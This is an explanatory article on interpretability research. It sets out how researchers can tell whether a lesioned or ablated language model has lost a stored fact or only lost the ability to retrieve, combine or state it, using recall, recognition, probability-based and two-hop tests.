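# Telling lost knowledge from lost ability to say it in language models after internal lesions

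## What a lesion can take away from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. It can complete many factual statements correctly using only its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. To study how it does this, researchers often remove or silence part of the model, then ask the same questions again and compare the answers. This deliberate damage is called a lesion, a term from neurology, where doctors infer what a brain region does from what patients lose after an injury to it. The inference can go wrong in a language model, because a model that stops giving a correct answer may have lost either the fact or something it needs to get from the fact to the answer.

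An intact model completes "Champagne comes from the country of" with "France", and "The capital of the country champagne comes from is" with "Paris". The second prompt is a composed task. It requires two facts, that champagne comes from France and that the capital of France is Paris. The bridge is the item that links these facts, here France, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Suppose a researcher now lesions the model, and it answers "Italy" or something vague about Europe where it used to answer "France" or "Paris". Four different losses could explain the failure, and a fifth possible explanation is not specific to champagne.

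### Five explanations for one wrong answer

Storage loss means that the lesion has destroyed the parameters or signals that carry the fact. Nothing left in the model links champagne to France directly, so rewording the question will not help. (The model might still get there by inference, from the facts that Champagne is a region around Reims and that Reims is in France. A correct answer after a lesion therefore does not quite prove that the original fact survived.)

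Access loss means that the weights still hold the fact but the lesioned run does not retrieve it. Unlesioned models can fail this way too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it in at least one context resembling the text it had learned from, and as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two in each direction. The strongest models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without writing out intermediate reasoning. The measure is behavioural, so it can miss facts that a model encodes, in which case the true gap between encoding and recall would be wider. This gap is a good reason not to assume that a wrong answer means a missing fact.

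Composition loss leaves the model able to retrieve and state the fact but unable to use it as a step towards another answer. It would say "France" and still miss "Paris". This loss doesn't affect answers to the direct question, so a wrong answer there means that something else has gone wrong, perhaps in addition. The Paris prompt alone can't distinguish composition loss from other losses. Intact models can fail in this way too. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models could combine two separately learned facts if they had learned one of them in ordinary pretraining, but failed when both facts were invented and taught separately.

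In expression loss, the model retrieves a fact and can use it in other processing, but cannot put it into words. A clear case would be a lesioned model that no longer produces "France" but still uses France as an intermediate step in producing "Paris". *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that three open models held more factual knowledge internally than they expressed in their output, which makes expression loss plausible. The finding is not an example of it, though, because expression loss also requires the unexpressed fact to affect other processing in the model.

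General damage is often a plausible explanation: the lesion has made the model worse at many things, including the champagne question. This is obvious if the output is gibberish. A model that still writes fluent sentences but has become somewhat less accurate about everything is more likely to mislead the experimenter, because its failure on champagne looks specific until someone tries other questions.

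One lesion can do several of these things at once.

### How a model turns a prompt into a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 interpretability paper, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

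Each layer makes two additions to that memory. Its attention block brings in information from the same and earlier token positions, through a number of parallel units, the attention heads. Its MLP block (for multilayer perceptron; some papers say "feed-forward") works on one position at a time and computes something new from what is already there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update, with some minor terms left out, as

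x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where x(i, ℓ) is the residual stream at token i after layer ℓ, a is what the attention block adds and m is what the MLP block adds. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a further function turns the scores into probabilities. The model produces "France" when "France" has the highest score.

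Each block only adds its contribution to a running total, so a researcher can lesion a block by setting its contribution to zero and letting the rest of the computation go on as before.

### The usual account of factual recall

The standard account of how a model recalls a fact comes from two studies. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*) traced factual predictions to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the positions of the subject's tokens, and changed individual facts by rewriting weights in those blocks. In 2023, Geva and colleagues worked out the sequence of steps in recall, using about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both small by present standards.

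Recall of a fact begins with a lookup at the entity. When the model reaches the last token of "champagne", its early MLP blocks add attributes of champagne, perhaps wine, bubbles, weddings and France, to the residual stream there. In the prompt "Champagne comes from the country of", this happens before the model has processed the words that show which attribute is needed. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised picture of how weights can do this, using the basketball player Michael Jordan. Certain weights connect an internal feature for Jordan to features for things that are true of him, so whenever the Jordan feature is active, those facts are added to the stream. Real models spread their features over many neurons, so we shouldn't expect to find a single connection from champagne to France.

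To check this step, Geva and colleagues translated the vector at the subject's last token into the 50 vocabulary items it pointed to most strongly. In the later layers, close to half of these items were related to the subject, such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark" for Iron Man. They then zeroed the MLP contributions at that position over ten consecutive layers. In the early layers, this cut the share of related terms by about 88%, while zeroing the attention contributions cut it by less than 30%.

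Next, the model moves the wanted attribute to the final position. Information about the relation (here, "comes from the country of") arrives there first, and attention heads in the upper layers then use it to select the wanted attribute from the others at "champagne". When the experimenters blocked the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, at somewhat earlier layers, lowered it by 35 to 45%.

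The information that reaches the final position is often the answer itself. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block wrote an update there whose top vocabulary item was the word the model went on to produce. At the subject's position, the same word had ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads were not simply copying the most prominent item. In 30% of these extractions (39% in GPT-J), a head's own parameters contained the link between subject and attribute. So some of what a model knows sits in the attention blocks, and even the work people cite for the claim that "facts are in the MLPs" does not show that all facts are there.

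This gives the different losses rough locations. Damage to the weights that supply France at "champagne" causes storage loss. If a lesion cuts the attention from the final position to "champagne", France may still be represented in the middle of the prompt but never reach the position where the model needs it to answer, which is access loss. Damage to the conversion from an internal France to the word would be expression loss. In the composed task, the model must also use France to find Paris, and a lesion can break that step alone. In an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once France is active in the part of Claude's activity that the company's J-lens method picks out, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent.

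Vision-language models may offer an unintended case of access loss. Developers build LLaVA-style systems on top of an ordinary language model and train them to answer questions about images. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that the underlying language models used early MLP blocks at the entity's tokens to recall facts, while the vision systems did not. The researchers then inserted the language model's MLP outputs into the vision system to measure how much factual recall came back. Recovery shows that the later stages can still use a looked-up fact, but not that the vision system's weights still hold it, because the inserted outputs came from the original model.

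### What later work changed

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this sequence as the standard account, but adds that the contributions of several mechanisms sum together. Other results are more directly relevant to lesions.

Where recall happens depends on the model and even on the word. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP blocks matter most in GPT-type models, whereas Qwen models rely more on attention. In 100 test sentences whose subject was a single token, the token right after the subject played a larger part in recall, possibly because one position gives the model too little room to accumulate the information it retrieves. If a tokenizer keeps "champagne" as one token, a lesion at only that position could miss part of the recall process.

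The larger revision comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), whose *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* examined which layers a model needs at the entity's position to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only a chosen subset of layers process Merkel and fed the skipped layers activations from a matching prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Over 2,000 prompts each in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the necessary set averaged about six and eight steps respectively, counting the initial embedding. A third of the LLaMA sets and more than three quarters of the Qwen sets had gaps of at least one layer. For about 80% of the facts in both models, the search also found another set of layers, larger and deeper in the network, that could produce the answer.

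This makes a lesion harder to interpret whether or not the model loses the fact. If the model loses "France" when a researcher silences one layer, the layer was necessary, but Hochman and colleagues point out that a necessary layer may do any of several things. It may extract the fact from the weights, prepare the entity's vector so that a later layer can extract the fact, or put an extracted fact into a form that the model can decode. Only the first of these is storage. If the model keeps "France", the silenced layer may still be the one that normally supplies it, with a backup taking over after the lesion. Earlier researchers had seen components compensate for ablated ones in this way and named it the hydra effect. Hochman and colleagues cannot say whether an undisturbed model uses the backups they found or whether these are leftovers from training.

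*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found similar evidence for facts that change with time, such as who held an office in a given year. In four open models, it identified one route through the subject's tokens and another that takes the date directly to the final position. For most questions, the models used both routes, and the contributions added up. The origin of champagne does not depend on the year, so this result applies to it only by analogy, but the result shows how a lesion could weaken an answer without removing it.

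### Lesions in the weights and lesions during a run

So far we have not distinguished between two kinds of lesion. A weight lesion changes the model's parameters, for example by deleting neurons or overwriting part of a matrix, and every later run uses the altered network. An ablation changes only an activation, one of the vectors computed during a run, by deleting or replacing it. The weights stay the same, so when the researcher switches the ablation off and asks about champagne again, the model outputs "France" as it did before.

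After an ablation, "lost" can only mean unavailable in that run, because the model's parameters survive. No ablation can therefore show that a model has permanently lost a fact. We can still speak of storage loss in a narrow sense, because zeroing the MLP outputs that write France into the residual stream destroys the signal that carries the fact, and nothing later in the run can recover it from that source.

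A weight lesion can destroy a stored fact, but it doesn't always. Geva and colleagues and Hochman and colleagues both discuss a 2023 finding that people can successfully edit a fact at places in the network other than where tracing methods locate it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that such edits work because they affect a stage the entity's vector has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored. If they are right, some weight edits cause a lasting loss of access but leave the stored fact mostly intact.

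How much this matters depends on the purpose. Interpretability researchers usually want to know what a component does, and ablation suits that purpose well. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the early MLP blocks, the subject's attributes largely disappeared, which showed what those blocks contribute to a normal run. It helped that the weights survived, because the researchers could silence one stretch of layers after another in the same model and compare each result with the same intact run.

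In unlearning, by contrast, a developer wants to permanently remove something from a trained model, such as a private person's address. An ablation during a test run can't show that the address is permanently gone. Even after a weight edit, the model's failure to give the address is weak evidence, because the edit might have broken the model's usual route to it and left a backup route open. The unlearning has then failed the person who lives there, even if the result is interesting to someone studying recall. Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that a model encoded but did not produce in any of a thousand attempts, and they warn that undisclosed knowledge could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information.

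## Testing one fact by recall, recognition and other forms of answer

We can't tell from one wrong answer whether a lesion has removed a fact or the model's ability to express it, but testing the same fact in several ways can narrow down the cause. A model that no longer completes "Champagne comes from the country of" with "France" may still pick France from a list, give the answer in German, or produce "champagne" when the question starts from France. These questions make different demands on retrieval and expression, so the ones the lesioned model still answers correctly are evidence of what it has lost. This assumes that the intact model answered them all correctly, and did so because it had stored the fact.

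### What the intact model knew

Models can complete a factual sentence correctly without having learned the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may answer "Sweden" because it has learned where the author was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. Meng and colleagues based their 2022 account of factual recall on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues went through these and judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts of this kind, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. (They measured obscurity by Wikipedia page views, which is a rough proxy.)

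This matters for lesions because guesses and memories seem to depend on different parts of the network. Saynova and colleagues sorted prompts by how the model had probably reached its answer. They found that the middle-layer MLP blocks mattered for recall, as the standard account predicts, while guesses and shortcuts depended more on late MLP blocks at the final position. If a researcher silences those late blocks and the model stops answering "Sweden", the researcher will record a lost fact even though the model may have lost only a guess.

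The Champagne example is quite prone to this problem because the name looks French and there are only about 200 countries to choose from, some far more likely than others. Gekhman and colleagues sorted question types by how easily a model could guess the answer. They classed "Which country was X created in?" as easy and "Who is X married to?" as hard.

One check is to ask the intact model about a made-up wine with a French-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues collected examples of shortcuts in a similar way, using made-up people, about whom no model can have memorised anything. If the model places the made-up wine in France too, it could have answered the champagne question without knowing anything about champagne. It may well know the fact as well, so the researcher should add facts for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as the origin of Château Musar, a Lebanese wine with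 a French name.

The intact model should also answer consistently. Saynova and colleagues counted a prediction as confident if it appeared among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and required a majority to be correct. Eight samples are enough for averages over thousands of facts but are less reliable for any single fact. A model that is right 69% of the time will still get all eight right about once in twenty tries. With an open model, the researcher can avoid this noise by reading the probability of "France" directly.

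Fresh samples drawn after choosing the facts also make a better baseline than the selection scores. Some facts pass the selection test by luck and will score lower the second time, even if the model is unchanged. A researcher who uses the selection scores as the baseline will attribute that drop to the lesion.

### What each form of question demands

| Form | Champagne version | What the model has to retrieve | What it has to express |
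| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | "Champagne comes from the country of" | France, starting from champagne | The word "France" |
| Paraphrase | "Which country makes champagne?" | The same, from other wording | The word "France" |
| Reversed question | "Which sparkling wine is France best known for?" | Champagne, starting from France | The word "champagne" |
| Multiple choice | The direct question with Italy, France, Spain and Portugal as options | Enough to tell the options apart | A letter |
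| Yes/no | "Does champagne come from France?" | Enough to accept France and reject Italy | "Yes" or "no" |
| Another language | "Aus welchem Land kommt Champagner?" | The same fact, from a German cue | The word "Frankreich" |
| Rank or probability | The direct-recall prompt, with the researcher reading the scores | France, starting from champagne | A raised score for "France", not necessarily the highest |

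Direct recall is the most demanding of these in one respect, because the model must find the answer without help and rank it above every other word in its vocabulary. A paraphrase changes only the cue. If the lesioned model answers incorrectly for one wording but correctly for four others, the fact is still available, and the lesion has probably disturbed how the model processes that one prompt.

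The reversed question changes more, because the lookup now starts at "France" instead of "champagne" and the model no longer has to produce the word "France". A lesion that only blocked that word as an output would not affect the answer. Good reversed questions are hard to write because each needs a single answer, and France makes many sparkling wines. Calderon and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Many films could have premiered there, so they added the director's name to the question. The added detail helps, but it also introduces a second fact, which the lesion may have damaged separately.

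Changing the language tests whether the loss is tied to particular words. French would be a poor choice for the champagne question, because the answer is spelled "France" in both languages, so German or Finnish ("Ranska") is better. If the model has lost "France" but still produces "Frankreich", the fact has survived and the damage is at or near the step that produces the English word. A failure in Finnish after a lesion is less informative, because the model may have been poor at Finnish questions beforehand. This form therefore needs its own baseline in the intact model.

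### Encoded facts that models cannot recall

WikiProfile, the benchmark behind the encoding and recall figures of Calderon and colleagues, is the most careful use of matched question forms so far. It has ten questions for each fact, for instance that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped to form the Scottish band Love and Money. Two test whether the model encodes the fact. In the first, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In the second, it gets the same passage followed by a question about the bassist. Four more questions test knowledge without the passage. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, and each pair has one formal and one conversational wording. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

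Each question receives a grade,

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

taken over the eight samples. The model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5, so an encoded fact needs one pass out of two and a known fact four out of four. The encoding questions always run without "thinking", meaning the intermediate reasoning that many models write before answering, because a model could use that reasoning to work out a fact it had never stored.

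Running the knowledge questions both with and without thinking gives five profiles. The table has the percentages for five of the 13 models.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
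| Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

The strongest models fail mostly because they cannot recall facts they have encoded, whereas the smallest model lacks most of the facts. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but could not be recalled without it, and less than 20% of those that were not encoded.

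Models failed to recall encoded facts more often when the facts were obscure or the question reversed the direction of the original text. Gemini 3 Pro encoded almost as many facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages as from the most-visited fifth (94.5% against 99.5%), but it recalled 63.3% of the encoded obscure facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the original text and 74% when it was reversed. Wording made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical tests, which suggests that the choice of paraphrase matters little, although the models tested were intact.

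The size of the gap between encoding and knowledge should be interpreted with caution, because passing four questions out of four is harder than passing one out of two. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, even if both kinds of question were equally difficult. Real answers to related questions are far from independent, so this can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it. Scoring each direction separately is a useful check, since it requires only two passes. Even in the easier direction, GPT-5 can't recall 17% of its encoded facts.

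The encoding questions are most useful when a lesioned model passes them. If it can continue an article about champagne with "France" but can't answer the bare question, the fact survives and access is the likely problem. If it fails both, the fact may be gone, but both tests require it to produce the word "France", so expression loss would cause the same failures.

### When recognition survives

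The word is easier to handle in a recognition test because the prompt already contains it. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer, but no harder in multiple choice, where they were easier for nine of the 13 models. They interpret this to mean that the model has the association in both directions but fails to recall it in one.

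Weak storage, as well as lost access, may explain why a lesioned model recognises "France" but can't produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and at one stage verification was well above chance while production was near zero. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, production collapsed, whereas verification fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

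A lesion that partly erases the champagne fact could therefore abolish recall but spare recognition, even if it doesn't damage retrieval. If recognition survives, something still connects champagne with France, but the connection may be weaker than before.

Supplying the answer creates a second problem. With "France" in the prompt, the model can run its lookup on France as well as on champagne, and may find champagne among the things it associates with the country. It then reaches the answer by a route that direct recall never uses. The reversed question helps detect this. If the lesioned model passes it, the route from France is intact, and success at recognition is only weak evidence about the route from champagne.

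Yes/no questions need care because models tend to answer yes. A model that always answers yes scores 100% on questions where yes is correct, so each of these needs a partner where no is correct, such as "Does champagne come from Italy?" The false answer being tested must be plausible. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London". They also report results for true and false answers separately. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

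A model may become more likely to agree with statements when it loses capacity. In the same study, smaller versions of commercial models kept their ability to accept true statements better than their ability to reject false ones. Lesioning a model is not the same as shrinking it, but it would be unwise to assume that the rate of yes answers stays the same after a lesion.

Weight edits raise a related difficulty. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed answer, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A model edited to place champagne in Italy may say yes when asked whether champagne comes from Italy and also when asked whether it comes from France. A researcher who asks only about France would conclude that the edit had failed, and one who asks only about Italy would conclude that it had replaced the old fact.

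### Correcting for guesses

Someone who knows nothing will get a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction is

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Suppose the language model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Its observed score will then be k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the formula.

Correcting for guessing can change a conclusion. Suppose a lesion lowers direct recall over a set of facts from 80% to 20%, and four-option recognition from 85% to 40%. Recognition appears to have declined less, but only because of guessing. The corrected recognition scores are (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 80% before the lesion and (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20% after it, the same as the recall scores. The distortion would be larger for a balanced set of yes/no questions, where chance is 50%.

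The formula assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that can only rule out Portugal will score above 25% with no more than a vague idea about wine. Models can also score well from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the options from three multiple-choice datasets. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat a baseline that always chose the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points. Options written by language models seem to make this easier. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 34% accuracy without the question, compared with 10% by chance, on SuperGPQA, a benchmark that its creators expanded with the help of a language model.

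A model that can answer from clues in the choices alone may not rely on those clues when it also sees the question. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 questions designed to expose such reliance and found no sign of it in any of 12 models. Those models were intact, though, and a model that has lost the relevant fact may be more likely to fall back on the clues.

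The researcher can measure chance instead of assuming it, by giving the lesioned model the options without the question and using that score in the formula. If that score is 34%, an observed 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 55%. The textbook value of 25% would have given 60%. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses another check, pairing each question with the options of a different question. A model that relies on the question should then fall to chance.

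A researcher testing only one fact can't average over many questions, but the same idea still works. They can keep the four countries as options and ask about prosecco, then port. If the model answers "France" every time, it is biased towards that answer, and its correct answer about champagne is weak evidence that it knows the fact. The same control is useful for direct recall, where the probability of a correct guess is low but not zero.

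### Letters and positions

Multiple choice also requires the model to connect an answer with a letter, and models have preferences among letters. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two possible causes. The model may favour the token "A" because it is common in text, or it may favour a position in the list, such as the last. When the researchers moved the correct answer through all four positions, some models avoided D. The bias could be much stronger in older models. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024), 17 models, 65% of those tested, answered mostly or only "A" when the researchers took the most probable letter as the answer.

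*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) describes the standard remedy, which is to ask the question with the options in different orders and average the probability of each option's content across those orders. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations of the list are enough because they place each country beside each letter once.

A lesion can reveal a position bias that did not show in the intact model. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four models that could detect position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95%. Above that range, the models were right so often that their letter preferences hardly affected the score. A lesion that lowers accuracy from 99% to 80% brings a model into the range where these preferences matter, so researchers who found no bias in the intact model should check again after the lesion.

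The lesion may also have damaged the link between letters and options, so a model could retrieve France and still give the wrong letter. A simple control is to ask a question that needs no knowledge, such as "Which of these options is the word France?" If the lesioned model fails that, its multiple-choice scores can't show whether it still knows the fact about champagne. Letting the model write out its choice in words also helps. *Bits or permutations?* cites a comparison in which written answers were more robust to reordering the options than first-token probabilities were when the two disagreed.

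### The score of the right answer

The tests so far require the model to give an answer. A researcher with access to its output scores can also measure how close it came to the correct one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt at this with Hits@k, the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the k highest-scoring tokens. For Llama 3 8B on questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Hits@1 was 17.2% and Hits@5 was 57.9%, which suggested that the model held far more of the answers than it gave.

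That figure is best treated as an upper limit. To handle answers that span several tokens, Tao and colleagues counted a hit whenever a token shared three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "Iran" is a hit for "France" because both contain "ran". Even with strict matching, a high rank can mean very little, because any good model will give high scores to several countries after "comes from the country of". If "France" ranks third for both champagne and sake, its rank reflects the type of question and how well known the country is. The useful measure is how much higher "France" scores for champagne than for drinks from elsewhere.

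The prompts in the same study allowed the models to reply "unsure", and the correct answer sometimes ranked just below that reply. When the researchers blocked "unsure", the accuracy of Llama 3 70B on the best-known DBpedia entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. A lesion might make a model reply "unsure" more often without removing any facts, so it makes sense to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

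Gekhman and colleagues turned the idea of closeness into a definition of knowledge. Take a question q, all the correct answers a and all the plausible wrong answers ã, and let Ω be the set of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Given some way S of scoring an answer, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K(q) = (1/|Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)],

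where the sum runs over the pairs in Ω, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The full definition averages this over different wordings of the question. If "France" outscores Spain, Portugal and Germany but not Italy, K is 3/4, even though the model would answer "Italy". Random scores would give about 1/2, so that is the level to compare a lesioned model with, not zero.

The definition is useful because S can be anything that assigns scores. The team used three "external" methods, which rely on the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of generating the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for length. The third, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer and takes the probability that the model marks it as correct. The "internal" method was a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations.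 The team tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with up to a thousand sampled answers per question as candidates.

The probe gave a higher K than any external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so where the best external method gave 0.50, the probe would typically give 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, which is a good reason to measure it in the model being studied. The study used only one wording per question because of the cost, so some of the gap might close if a better wording drew out the answer. Calderon and colleagues suggest that better wording might also draw out hidden knowledge in general.

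Among the external methods, P(True) performed best in every setting. This fits what Davidson and colleagues found, because P(True) is a form of recognition. The methods can give very different results for the same question. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave a probability of 0.76 to "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. K for this question was 3/8 by raw probability, 2/8 after the length adjustment, 5/8 by P(True) and 8/8 by the probe.

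The length adjustment can overcorrect. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so long answers tend to get low scores. Taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens is meant to compensate for this. But a four-token country name might have a first token with a probability of 0.01 and other tokens that are certain once the first is in place. The model would give this answer 1% of the time, yet its adjusted score would be the fourth root of 0.01, about 0.32. That is higher than the 0.30 for a one-token answer that the model would give 30% of the time.

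Reading only the first token avoids this but can leave the answer ambiguous, since "United" could begin either "United Kingdom" or "United States". The easiest solution for a lesion study is to choose facts whose right and wrong answers are all single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Where that isn't possible, the model can write its answer freely and a separate, undamaged model can judge it. Exact string matching is a poor substitute because models often word correct answers differently from the reference. When Gekhman and colleagues checked it against human labels, it identified only 19 to 40% of the correct answers.

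### Comparing the forms on the same facts

A lesion study should compare recall and recognition using questions about the same facts, in the same words. If the recall questions are about wines and the multiple-choice questions are about capitals, a difference in scores after the lesion may only mean that the lesion affected answers about wines. The WikiProfile design avoids this problem by pairing every recall question with a multiple-choice version that has the same wording.

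Matching also allows a more informative analysis than comparing two averages. Suppose the intact model could recall and recognise 100 facts, and after the lesion it can recall only 20. The other 80 are the interesting cases. If the lesioned model picks the right option out of four for 20 of them, it is doing no better than chance, and there is no sign that anything remains of those facts. If it picks the right option for 60, it scores 75%, or 67% after the correction for guessing, so it still recognises about 53 of the 80 facts it can no longer recall, and those are worth investigating further.

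## Testing the same fact inside a multi-step question

The questions in the previous section ask for the fact itself, but a model may also need the fact to answer a different question. For example, it can complete "The capital of the country champagne comes from is" with "Paris" by using the fact that champagne comes from France, without saying "France". If a lesioned model no longer answers "France" when asked where champagne comes from but still answers "Paris" here, it has probably kept the fact and lost only the ability to state it. That conclusion needs several checks, because intact models often fail two-step questions even when they know both facts, and sometimes answer correctly without using either.

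### Two places for the fact

Researchers call each fact in a multi-step question a hop, so a question that needs two facts is a two-hop question. In the Paris question above, the champagne fact is the first hop and France is the bridge, an intermediate answer that is left unstated. The fact can also be the second hop, as in the ship question, "The drink traditionally used to christen ships comes from the country of". Here champagne is the bridge and France is the answer, so the model has to output "France".

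Assuming that the intact model answers all three questions correctly, the different losses predict these results:

| Loss | Direct recall ("France") | Fact as first hop ("Paris") | Fact as second hop (ship question, "France") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage loss | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Access loss | Fails | Usually fails, but survives if this wording reaches the fact by another route | Usually fails, with the same exception |
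| Composition loss | Survives | Fails | Fails if the model can't chain facts at all, survives if it only can't use France as a step |
| Expression loss | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| General damage | Gets worse | Gets worse, often by more | Gets worse, often by more |

The prediction for expression loss assumes the model can still say "Paris". Asking for the capital of France checks this and also tests the other fact in the chain. If the lesioned model can't answer, the multi-step question can't show what it knows about champagne.

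The ship question can't help distinguish storage loss from expression loss, because the model fails it in both cases, but it can reveal access loss. Its prompt doesn't contain the word "champagne", so a lesion that only disrupts the lookup at that word may not affect the answer. A model that answers "France" to the ship question but not to the direct one still has the fact and can still say "France".

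Wrong answers are worth recording too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains and found that when the models failed, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. If a lesioned model answers the Paris question with "France", that is much better evidence of composition loss than "Rome" would be, because the model stopped at the intermediate step.

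### When speaking and reasoning share a representation

The prediction for expression loss also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a lesion can remove the model's ability to say "France" without removing France as a step in its reasoning. If one internal representation serves both purposes, removing it stops the model from answering either "France" or "Paris". The model then fails all three questions, as it would after storage loss, even though the weights that hold the fact are untouched. Anthropic's J-lens results on two-hop prompts make such sharing a serious possibility.

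The Paris question is much more informative when the model answers it correctly. If the model fails direct recall but gets the Paris question right, that is good evidence that the fact survives, provided no shortcut explains the answer. If it fails both, the cause could be storage loss, access loss or damage to a shared representation, and more two-hop questions of the same kind won't show which.

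Models can sometimes state a fact but fail to use it in a multi-step question. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters changed facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person. The retrained models recalled 97 to 100% of the new facts, and before retraining they knew 86 to 91% of the facts needed for the next step. But they correctly answered only about 30% of the questions in which the new fact was an unstated intermediate step. Before retraining, they answered 51 to 54% correctly with their original facts in the same position. When the new fact came last and was itself the answer, the retrained models were right 81 to 89% of the time.

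According to Shi, this happens because ordinary training on a new fact produces the answer word near the output, while the second hop reads its bridge from the middle layers, where the old country is still in place. Transplanting the right representation into those layers largely repaired the answers, which supports this account. It shows that a model can have a fact in a form that it can output but not use. Expression loss requires the reverse, a fact that the model can use but not output, and an experiment on newly taught facts can't show that a lesion produces it.

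The same experiment shows how mixing the two positions can hide a failure. In one model's test set, the new fact came last in 241 of the 300 two-hop questions. Plain retraining scored 71% on the standard measure but only 30% on bridge questions. Reporting one average for all two-hop questions could hide either composition loss or expression loss in the same way.

### How often two facts should combine

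A two-hop question can go wrong in two places, so we should expect a lower score on it than on either fact. Let p₁ be the probability that the model gets from champagne to France, and p₂ the probability that it gets from France to Paris. The probability that both steps succeed is p₁ multiplied by the probability of the second step given the first. If the two successes are independent, the second term is just p₂, and

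p(two-hop) ≈ p₁ × p₂.

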